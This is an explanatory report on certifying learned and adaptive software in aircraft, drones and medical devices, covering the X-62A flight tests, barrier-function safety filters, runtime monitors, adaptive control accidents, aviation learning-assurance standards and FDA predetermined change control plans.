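In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph (DefenseScoop (2024)). An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a person has very little time to notice and correct an error.

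Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that could turn the AI off. They never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for US Air Force testers, explains that the aircraft also has automatic protection that prevents it from going out of control. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this "safety trip system" let the team fly updated AI programs within hours, without airworthiness problems.

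These flights are weak evidence of how reliable the AI pilots were. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. The software also kept changing, so the early flights partly tested a different program. There is better evidence about the arrangement around the AI, which let engineers replace large amounts of flight-critical code without seeking a new months-long approval.

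That arrangement included two trained pilots and a test range. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told reporters the purpose was to show that his team could test AI safely in air combat. An operational drone has no safety pilots, so its automatic monitor and fallback would also have to do the pilots' work.

### The barrier-function flights

A year after the dogfights, the X-62A carried a safety filter based on barrier functions. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with 14 test points. As far as they know, nobody had used such a filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. A human pilot flew it and tried to break the limits.

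The filter, Guardrails, did not search for the nearest permitted command. For a jet, that search requires calculating how h responds to small changes in each part of the aircraft's state, which takes a lot of computing. Guardrails instead predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, and the smallest margin along the predicted path serves as h. The filter then blends two commands:

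u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h ≥ 0

u_pilot is the pilot's command, u_backup is the command for the backup manoeuvre, and λ is the backup's share of control. The designer chooses β, which sets how late and how suddenly the backup takes over. If the survey drone used this method with β = 0.1 per metre, the backup would have 14% of the control at a margin of 20 m, 61% at 5 m and 100% at 0 m.

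In one test, the filter kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both limits. In another, it held the jet parallel to a virtual fence for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, including some that combined the fence, a minimum altitude and a 4 g limit on the acceleration the pilot felt.

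The flights also revealed weaknesses. The jet exceeded its acceleration limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. The filter sometimes intervened well before the jet neared the minimum altitude, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the filter. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which the filter was not limiting. Designers can fix each of these problems, for instance by adding a margin or a speed limit, but only after discovering it.

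Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, since at 95% confidence they rule out only rates above about one in five. A neural network might also issue stranger or faster commands than any test pilot would. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, so independent tests would be useful. The team's earlier trials with a small quadcopter may be more relevant to the survey drone's maker. In those trials, the filter kept the quadcopter from crossing a virtual fence by braking it to a stop from more than 100 km/h.

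### What a monitor cannot measure

A barrier function needs a number that falls as danger grows, such as one based on distance, height or speed. It can't reliably judge whether a camera image shows a soldier or a farmer, because calculating that number would require the same kind of image recognition that nobody can verify. Livermore and Leonard add that the line between "safe" and "unsafe" is often blurred and hard to draw in advance.

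Designers can sometimes turn a vague danger into a measurable one. To account for the hard turns that wear out the drone's frame, they can add the number of turns so far to the state x and define h as the number remaining. They can also mark a school playground on the map. But someone must think of each danger first. AIAA points out that aircraft today rely largely on people to handle failures that nobody planned for, and regards the absence of those people from autonomous systems as a significant gap.

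A different kind of monitor may help by estimating whether the neural network can handle its current situation. Hobbs and colleagues tested a small satellite whose network had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They trained a "watchdog" on simulations to predict from the network's internal activity whether the network would meet both requirements. In one test in orbit, the satellite turned away from the Sun and missed the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds. The watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

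Six minutes would be plenty of time to hand control to another program, but this was one event on one satellite. The prediction is also statistical, so it cannot guarantee that a system stays within a limit, as a barrier function can if its model is correct. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend using watchdogs together with safety filters. They left the results of their own filter for a later paper.

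### When the monitor has bad data

If the satellite signal puts the drone 30 m from where it is, the monitor can calculate h correctly and still let the drone cross the fence. ASTM's input manager is supposed to catch such errors by checking whether the data make physical sense. For example, a 50 m jump in position in a tenth of a second would mean the drone was flying at 500 m/s, so the input manager can reject the reading.

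A gradual error is harder to detect. An enemy who shifts the apparent position by half a metre per second moves it 30 m in a minute, without a suspicious jump. The monitor could compare the satellite position with a camera's view of landmarks, or with motion sensors that need no outside signals. These sensors add cost and have their own errors, so the designer must also increase the margin. If the position may be wrong by 4 m, the monitor must step in at 29.5 m instead of 25.5 m.

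### When the monitor steps in for no reason

A larger margin leads to more needless interventions. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm once every 100 hours and real danger arises once every 10,000 hours. Users would then see 100 false alarms for every real one, and some would look for a way to turn the monitor off. For this reason, F3269 advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms.

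Smoothing the data can reduce false alarms, but it delays the response. If the drone receives ten positions a second and the monitor averages the last five, the average lags 0.2 seconds behind the drone. At 15 m/s, the drone travels 3 m in that time. The designer has to add those 3 m to the stopping distance, which makes the monitor intervene earlier and cancels part of the benefit.

A gentle filter makes needless interventions less disruptive. A power company would probably tolerate a drone that slows slightly near a fence more often than necessary, but not one that stops and abandons the survey.

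### When the fallback is not good enough

A monitor is useful only if it has something safer to switch to. Landing and hovering may both be unsafe over enemy territory. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that can complete the mission as well as prevent a crash. The army's drone could fall back on its old flight controller, which flies less smoothly in gusts but can still get the drone to the target.

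However, Nagarajan and colleagues require the fallback to work safely in all conditions where the unverified controller is used. If the old controller can handle winds up to 12 m/s and the neural network can handle 18 m/s, the maker may not use the network above 12 m/s. If the network failed in a 16 m/s gust, the drone would have to switch to a controller even less able to handle that wind. The power company would get steadier pictures from the new network but would not be allowed to fly in stronger winds.

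Livermore and Leonard observe that as a drone takes on harder tasks, its fallback must become more robust too. The maker could build a better fallback, but one that could do everything the network does might be nearly as hard to verify as the network. Where an army accepts losing the vehicle, deliberately crashing it in an empty field may count as a safe fallback.

### When two monitors disagree

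Suppose a helicopter approaches the survey drone while the drone is above a power line. A collision monitor requires the drone to descend at 2 m/s or more, but the monitor for live wires limits its descent to 1 m/s. No command satisfies both limits, so a filter that looks for the nearest permitted command finds none.

If a system has several monitors, F3269 requires an arbitrator, a trusted function that picks one response, for instance the one with the lowest risk. Here that probably means descending towards the wire, because losing a drone is better than endangering a helicopter crew. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to make such choices.

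The US Air Force faces this conflict in its fighters, since a jet that pulls up to avoid a hill might climb into another aircraft. According to Weber, engineers have merged Auto GCAS with a system that avoids other aircraft. On the X-62A, Guardrails handled several limits by using the smallest of their margins as h. This worked because a single manoeuvre, the level turn, kept the jet away from both the fence and the altitude limits. A survey drone between a helicopter and a live wire may have no single manoeuvre that avoids both.

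### Verifying the monitor

A monitor is software too, and may contain faults. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot. They describe the conditions to watch for, and a compiler translates the description into C, a common programming language. A fault in the compiler could produce a monitor that does not match its description.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each translation. It tries to prove that the description and the C program always give the same output for the same input, and that the C program either cannot crash or crashes only when the description would also fail. To do this, it checks that the two start in matching states and that every step from matching states leads to matching states. If both conditions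 hold, the two can never diverge.

The tool found several faults in the compiler, which its developers have since corrected. One affected a function that should return 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The C version returned 1 for zero. If the survey drone's monitor had used this function to tell whether the drone was approaching a fence, it might have treated a hovering drone as heading for a collision.

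The project took just under a year, which suggests that a company could realistically produce such proofs for a small monitor. The tool is mostly automatic, so engineers can repeat the proof whenever they change the description.

Scott and colleagues make clear that the tool covers verification but not validation. It can prove that the C program correctly uses a braking figure of 5 m/s², but not that the drone still brakes at that rate with a heavier camera. Someone has to measure the braking again, or the drone has to measure it before each flight.

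## Can a system that is retrained or goes on learning be certified?

A drone that measures its own braking before each flight is adapting in a small way. Engineers have experimented with much larger adaptations since the 1950s, including flight controllers that change themselves in the air. Aviation regulators are now developing ways to approve machine-learned models that stay frozen in service, though not yet for the most critical functions. A maker that retrains such a model needs new evidence for the new version. The main draft standard does not cover models that keep learning in flight.

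### A rocket plane that adjusted its own controls

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had much less effect in the thin air at high altitude. A controller can compensate by raising its gains, so that it responds more strongly. Pilots of the first two X-15s selected the gains themselves, but the third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that set them automatically.

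*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the third X-15, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll, but ground controllers kept telling him he was doing well. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

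The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation) and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The resulting loads broke up the aircraft, and Adams died.

Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to this oscillation but trace the accident to several failures. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment because they did not consider it flight-critical. Adams also appears to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed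 crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The aircraft had survived 64 earlier flights, too few to show a low accident rate. An adaptive controller is also harder to test than a fixed one because its response depends on what happened earlier in the flight. Testers who recreate a particular speed and altitude may not recreate the gains the controller would have reached by that point in a real flight.

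### Proving that an adaptive controller settles down

Researchers later looked for adaptive controllers they could prove were stable. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the X-15's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed a provably stable replacement for the MH-96.

A simplified controller for the survey drone shows how such a proof works. Let x be the error in the drone's tilt. Without control, the error grows at a rate of ax, but the engineers do not know a because it depends on the payload. The controller pushes back with gain k, so

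dx/dt = ax − kx

It also raises the gain for as long as an error remains:

dk/dt = γx²

where γ sets how fast it adapts. To prove that the error disappears, an engineer chooses any number k* larger than a and defines

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

This is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of stored energy. It can never be negative, and its rate of change simplifies to

dV/dt = (a − k*)x²

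Because k* is larger than a, V falls whenever there is an error. V cannot fall forever, so the error must shrink to zero, whatever the value of a. The controller does not need the value of a or k*, which appear only in the proof.

The proof assumes that the motors respond instantly and with unlimited force. Real motors and control surfaces have limits, and the controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move.

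The proof also assumes perfect sensors. Suppose sensor noise keeps the measured error at about 1°, and γ is 0.01 in matching units. The gain rises by 0.01 every second, or 36 in an hour, even though the drone is flying level. Eventually the gain becomes so high that a slight delay in the motors makes the drone oscillate. Designers can prevent this by making the controller ignore small errors and by capping the gain.

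### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA used similar precautions in 2006, when it flew a modified F-15 fighter with three neural networks that kept learning in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the networks adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands. The team simulated damage by locking one side of the horizontal tail, or by changing the control of the small wings near the nose to make the aircraft less stable. Without any information about the failure, the networks changed their weights to bring the aircraft's response closer to the intended one.

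The networks ignored small errors, and the team limited the size of the networks' weights. A "floating limiter" also checked the networks' commands against a window that moved slowly with them. A large correction for a damaged tail could pass if it built up gradually, but a sudden jump would hit the edge of the window. The system would switch off if the command stayed at the edge or crossed a fixed outer limit.

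The team also used the system only below the speed of sound, between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and only for manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 70% of the design limit. The cockpit controls allowed about 450 test configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them.

The engineers had wanted the aircraft to monitor its own structural loads, but the model needed too much memory. They later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. They had to correct its limits after comparing them with flight measurements, and each correction to an onboard version would have meant changing and retesting the flight software.

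Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that with the tail surface locked, learning generally improved the pitch response but also made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations, which the pilot's own corrections helped to sustain. Limits on the networks' commands could protect the aircraft from a sudden failure, but they could not ensure it would be easy to fly.

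### Why learning controllers stayed out of commercial aircraft

Jacklin (2008) reports in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the certification process had kept learning controllers out of commercial aircraft. A more limited method, gain scheduling, was already in use. Engineers calculate controller gains for different flight conditions in advance, and the aircraft looks them up in flight. If a table covers 20 speeds and 10 altitudes, engineers can check all 200 entries before certification.

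In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) pointed out that civil certification assumes engineers have completely specified and verified a system's correct behaviour before it enters operation. A learning controller conflicts with this assumption because it develops some of its behaviour in operation. Its maker can specify the learning rule and prove limits on what the controller can do, as in the tilt example, but such proofs are much harder for a large neural network.

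NASA has continued to use adaptive control where it sees a benefit. The design for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### How engineers gather evidence for a frozen model

Most current work on certification avoids the problem by freezing the model before it enters service. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, explain that developers can still use data from service to train a new version on the ground and replace the frozen one.

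EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, introduced a "W-shaped" process for this in 2020.

The W-shaped process takes its name from the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for conventional development. They work down the left side of the V from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. The W joins two Vs. In the first, developers design, train and verify the model, usually on powerful computers on the ground. In the second, they install it on the vehicle's own computer and verify it again.

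Suppose the survey drone's maker wants a model that detects power lines in camera pictures. The process might run as follows.

1. Engineers define what the model must do, assess the danger if it fails and set its development assurance level.
2. They turn the drone's ODD into conditions that affect the pictures. "Daylight" might become low sun, high sun and cloud, and "farmland" might become bare soil, crops and snow.
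3. They write requirements for the data, such as the share of pictures with low sun, then collect and label the pictures. Each picture goes into only one set, for training, tuning or testing.
4. They train the model and freeze its weights.
5. They test it on unseen pictures.
6. They convert it to run on the drone's computer and check that its answers are still good enough.

The last step matters because the drone's computer may store the weights less precisely to save memory, and the model could then miss a wire that the original barely detected.

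Data requirements partly serve the purpose that traceable code serves in conventional software. In the case of wires against snow, an engineer can point to the requirement for snowy pictures, the pictures themselves and the test results. Conventional tests of whether every part of the code has run are of little use for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

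If the maker retrains the model on more pictures of the same kinds of wire, it can reuse the requirements and much of the data, but it has to repeat the tests on the new weights. If it also wants the drone to fly at night, it has to return to the second step, because that changes the ODD.

### What a set of test pictures can prove

A model generalises if it performs well on new data from the conditions it was designed for. EASA's guidance asks for a numerical bound on how far performance may fall between the tests and real use. One simple bound comes from statistics. If a frozen model makes errors on a fraction ê of n independent test pictures, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

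ê + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

If the error rate on 10,000 test pictures is 1%, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 2.2%. This holds only if the pictures are a random sample of those the drone will encounter. If they are video frames from ten flights, many will be nearly identical, and the evidence will be much weaker than 10,000 independent pictures would provide.

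Retraining creates a further problem if developers keep using the same test set. An army that updates its model every three days produces about 120 versions a year. To be 95% confident that all 120 bounds hold, it must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(120/δ), which raises the margin to 2.0 points. This margin is valid only if the developers did not use earlier test results to guide later training. If they did, the model may have become good at that particular test, and they need new test pictures.

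Robustness tests measure how well the model performs under disturbances, such as raindrops on the lens or a wire partly hidden by a branch. Developers can also test whether the model's confidence scores are accurate. About 90% of the wires detected with 90% confidence should be real.

Nobody has settled how much of this evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues list suitable kinds of evidence but leave open how much evidence a function of a given criticality needs. An error rate of 2.2% per picture might be harmless in a photo archive, but it would be far too high for a drone that has only one chance to see a wire.

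### Where the standards and rules stand

The main standard for learning assurance is unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing it under two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee expected to publish the first issue in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An early ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a later target date of 31 December 2026.

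The first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples before service and then frozen (offline supervised learning). It will not cover functions at level A or B, where failures could be catastrophic or nearly so. The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained model is therefore different software, and its maker has to show that it is also correct.

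A second issue should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. By the end of June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

EASA is developing rules and guidance in parallel. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. De Cacqueray and colleagues describe such specifications as soft law, which EASA planned to use at first instead of binding rules.

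EASA publishes its technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The 2024 issue covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, AI based on logic and explicit rules, and Level 3 ("advanced automation"), in which the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A survey drone that flew a whole inspection without supervision would probably be Level 3. Consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August.

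Adding reinforcement learning to the guidance does not necessarily allow systems to keep learning in service. The survey drone's maker could train a gust controller by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it before installation. The army's navigation software raises a different problem because it would keep changing its weights during a flight.

EASA also expects makers to manage frozen models after approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists monitoring and change management among the evidence a regulator needs. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect "data drift", which occurs when real inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. For example, if a power company replaced its glass insulators with plastic ones over ten years, the model's error rate would rise even though its weights stayed the same. Changes to the computer that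 runs the model also matter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis to determine which evidence the maker must reassess.

The FAA has instead started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function needs only level D. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complied with the rules.

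According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, including its precision, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Which kind of evidence approval depends on affects how much work a maker must do after retraining. If it is mainly evidence about the process, the maker can reuse much of it by repeating the same process for the new version. If it is measurements of the model, the maker has to repeat them each time, though it can automate many of them.

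### Airbus applies the process to two military systems

De Cacqueray and colleagues examined whether the W-shaped process would work for military aircraft. They applied it to two invented examples, aerial refuelling and target recognition, concentrating on the first V of the W.

In the refuelling example, a neural network finds the receiving aircraft in pictures from the tanker's cameras. The engineers assigned it level D because its failure should have no more than minor safety effects. They wrote data requirements to match the conditions in which the tanker would operate. In the main data sets, 30% of the pictures must show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% neither. Sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons must each make up a quarter of the pictures. The model must also work when the refuelling boom partly or entirely hides the other aircraft.

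The network draws a box around each aircraft, and testers compare it with the correct box. They divide the area where the boxes overlap by the total area the two cover. If both boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and the network's is 2 pixels too far to the right, they overlap by 80 pixels and cover 120, so the score is 0.67. The engineers would measure accuracy with minimum scores ranging from 0.5 to 0.95, but did not specify how accurate the network must be.

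Pictures from test flights could not cover all the conditions, so the developers would add computer-generated ones. The assumption that good performance on simulated clouds carries over to real ones would also need to be checked.

In the second example, a drone uses a model to recognise military vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared images. The engineers assigned the model to level E, the level for functions with no safety effect, because a human operator receives the results and makes the decisions. They still recommend learning assurance because the mission depends on the model.

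Level E is reasonable for flight safety, since the drone will not crash if it labels a tractor as a tank. But the label could contribute to someone's death if the operator trusts it. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also made the final decision, and had been trained to trust the system. An army therefore needs a separate assessment of what people will do with the model's answers.

The target recognition data must cover day, night and the transition between them, as well as snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. Decoys must appear in 10% of the ordinary pictures and 40% of those for robustness tests. The requirements set a share for each condition but not for combinations of conditions. Pictures that contain only vehicles make up 12% of the data, night pictures a third and snow pictures a fifth. If the conditions are independent, only about eight of 10,000 ordinary pictures would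 show vehicles alone at night in snow with decoys. An enemy who discovered a weakness in those combined conditions could exploit it repeatedly.

The example also shows how a condition can be lost between documents. The system requirements include desert, but it is not among the five environments in the data requirements. A test set based on those five would not reveal the omission, so reviewers would need to notice it.

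De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the process could be applied to both examples, but that military use causes three difficulties. The first is secrecy. An army may not tell the maker where it will fly or share its pictures, so the ODD may be incomplete. The model could then pass every test and still fail in the place the army kept secret. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in training. The army could, for instance, run the last stage of training on its own premises, but it would need specialists who could produce evidence as well as train models.

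Secondly, the enemy can change the conditions with decoys or infrared jammers. Developers can train and test the system against such tricks, but only those they can imagine or have already seen.

Military models may need updates more often than the civil standard, ED-324, is designed for. De Cacqueray and colleagues consider two options: updates that are frozen and approved again, and online learning. They note that ED-324 does not cover online learning and may need adjustments to allow faster updates. They did not measure how long approval would take, and they report no results from a trained model. Their work shows that engineers can write suitable requirements for military systems, but not that a model would meet them or that an authority would accept the evidence.

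### Choosing between freezing, guarding and excluding learned software

Freezing the model and approving each version makes it clear which version was tested. Every drone in a fleet can run the same version, engineers can reproduce a failure on the ground, and the operator can return to the previous version if an update causes trouble. Approving each version causes delay, which matters most to an army whose enemy keeps changing its camouflage. The maker can shorten the delay by automating its tests, keeping new test images in reserve and agreeing beforehand on how it will retrain the model.

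Online learning removes that delay but gives every drone its own configuration. After a month of flights in different places, 100 drones could have 100 different sets of weights. An investigator would need to know which weights a drone had when it crashed, so each drone would have to record its own. The maker could limit the divergence by restoring the approved weights before every takeoff, but the drone would then lose what it had learned.

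A guarded envelope, in which a trusted monitor takes over at set limits, can make adaptation safer. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers it a way to certify adaptive control for an undamaged aircraft, but sees a difficulty when the adaptation is meant to save a damaged one. The certified controller that would take over was designed for an intact aircraft, so the guard has to be removed just when the danger is greatest. In his view, nobody could certify an automatic switch for removing it, and pilots would never use a manual one.

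By this reasoning, the survey drone's gust controller is a fairly good candidate for guarded learning. If it learns badly, the old controller can still fly the intact drone, provided the wind is within that controller's limits. Learning to fly with a broken propeller would be a poor candidate, because the old controller might not be able to fly the damaged drone. Even for gusts, the maker may not be able to use the guard to justify treating the network as less critical. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA initially does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be lowered merely because the component is part of a larger system.

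The most cautious choice is to keep learned software out of safety functions. Early approvals come close to this, since Collins's network only advises pilots. But this restriction would rule out some useful safety functions that conventional software may perform much worse, such as recognising a person in a field where the drone is about to land. A function can also become safety-related through use. If the power company stops sending inspectors because it trusts the drone's labels, a missed crack could eventually bring down a live wire.

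The best choice therefore depends on the function. In the table, "ground" means that the model changes only between flights.

| Learned function of the survey drone | Where it could learn | Main evidence needed for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling insulators after landing | Ground | Accuracy on old and new insulators, especially if the labels replace inspections |
| Recognising vehicles under camouflage | Ground, with frequent updates | New test pictures, including decoys, and trials with operators |
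| Steadying the drone in gusts | In flight, within tight limits | Proof or tests of the limits, the monitor and the fallback |
| Matching landmarks during jamming | Ground at first | Accuracy on recorded flights over varied terrain |

Landmark matching is the hardest of the four to guard. The drone uses it when satellite signals are unreliable, so a monitor has little independent information about the drone's position. If the software learned to confuse two similar river bends, it might report a position several kilometres off with high confidence, and a monitor that relied on that position would not detect the error. The army could instead record pictures and motion data during jamming, retrain the software after landing and test the new version on earlier flights. The drone would not improve during its first flight through the new jamming, but the army could find a mistake in the learning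 before the next flight.

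## Can changes be approved before they are made?

A maker that has to seek approval for every retrained model could instead ask the authority to approve the retraining in advance. They would agree on which changes are allowed and which tests each new version must pass. The maker could then install any version that passed, without applying again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea furthest.

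### A plan for changing a medical device

Like an aviation authority, the FDA evaluates a product at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

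A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with limits that each version must meet. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The survey drone's maker might write a similar plan for the model that detects power lines.

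| Part of the plan | Possible content for the survey drone |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model up to four times a year to detect new types of wire, in daylight, with the same camera |
| Modification protocol | Use test pictures from regions that supplied no training pictures. Install the new version only if it detects at least 95% of the new wires and is at most 2 percentage points worse than the original on old wires |
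| Impact assessment | Check whether a larger model would delay the flight software or drain the battery, including after several updates |

The FDA recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific, and linking each change to its own tests. If a new version does not meet its limits and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

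The agency leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original sensitivity was 95% and the margin is 2 points, so the maker must show that the new version detects at least 93% of emergencies. If it detects 95% of 1,000 recorded emergencies, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 93.9%, so the new version passes. If it detects 95% of only 100, the lower limit is about 91.4%, so it fails. The maker needs about 320 emergencies to pass with that score.

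If each version's sensitivity could be 2 percentage points lower than the previous version's, ten updates could reduce it from 95% to 75%. The FDA therefore wants makers to test each new version against the original device as well as the one it replaces.

### What falls outside the plan

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. If the retrained intensive-care software turned out to predict emergencies, the maker could not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan had no tests for predictions.

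Changing the test procedure can also take an update outside the plan. In another FDA example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains it but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. The FDA would then require a new application, even though it had approved that kind of change.

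A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the agency can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the guidance, stress that a plan covers only changes the maker carries out exactly as authorised.

The guidance allows for models that update themselves and updates that differ between hospitals. The agency suggests that makers define guardrails for automatic updates but has not settled what the guardrails should be. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, listed this among the open questions for mental health devices that use generative AI.

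### Few makers have a plan

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers also looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. They relied on FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential files.

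Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was keeping makers from writing plans. One possibility is that a plan requires makers to design tests for changes they may never need. Many makers leave their models unchanged. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after approval, notes that devices on the market are generally locked.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers retrained Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not be meaningfully worse than the old one for any subgroup the developers examined. The developers could thus still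 use the original targets for a substantially different model.

### An insulin pump with fixed guardrails

Automated insulin pumps combine user settings with limits that users cannot change. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can make them lose consciousness. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the pump.

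The FDA authorised one such program, Control-IQ, in December 2019. Users enter their normal insulin rate and a correction factor, which is how much one unit of insulin lowers their glucose. The program predicts their glucose 30 minutes ahead and follows fixed rules.

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop the background flow of insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce the flow |
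| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the user's normal rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increase the flow |
| Above 180 | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the program predicts a level of 230. It targets 110 for correction doses, so it calculates (230 − 110)/40 = 3 units. If no earlier insulin is still active, it gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units.

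If the user had mistakenly entered 10 instead of 40, the program would calculate 12 units. Sixty percent of that is 7.2, but a fixed cap limits the dose to 6. Six units would still lower this user's glucose by 240 mg/dL, which is more than the predicted level of 230. The program would soon stop the pump, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the user would have to eat sugar quickly. A cap that suits the whole population may be far too high for one person with a wrong setting.

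In a six-month trial by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a pump without it. The Control-IQ group's time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. But 112 people over six months add up to 56 years of use, which is only enough to show with 95% confidence that such episodes happen less often than about once in 19 years of use.

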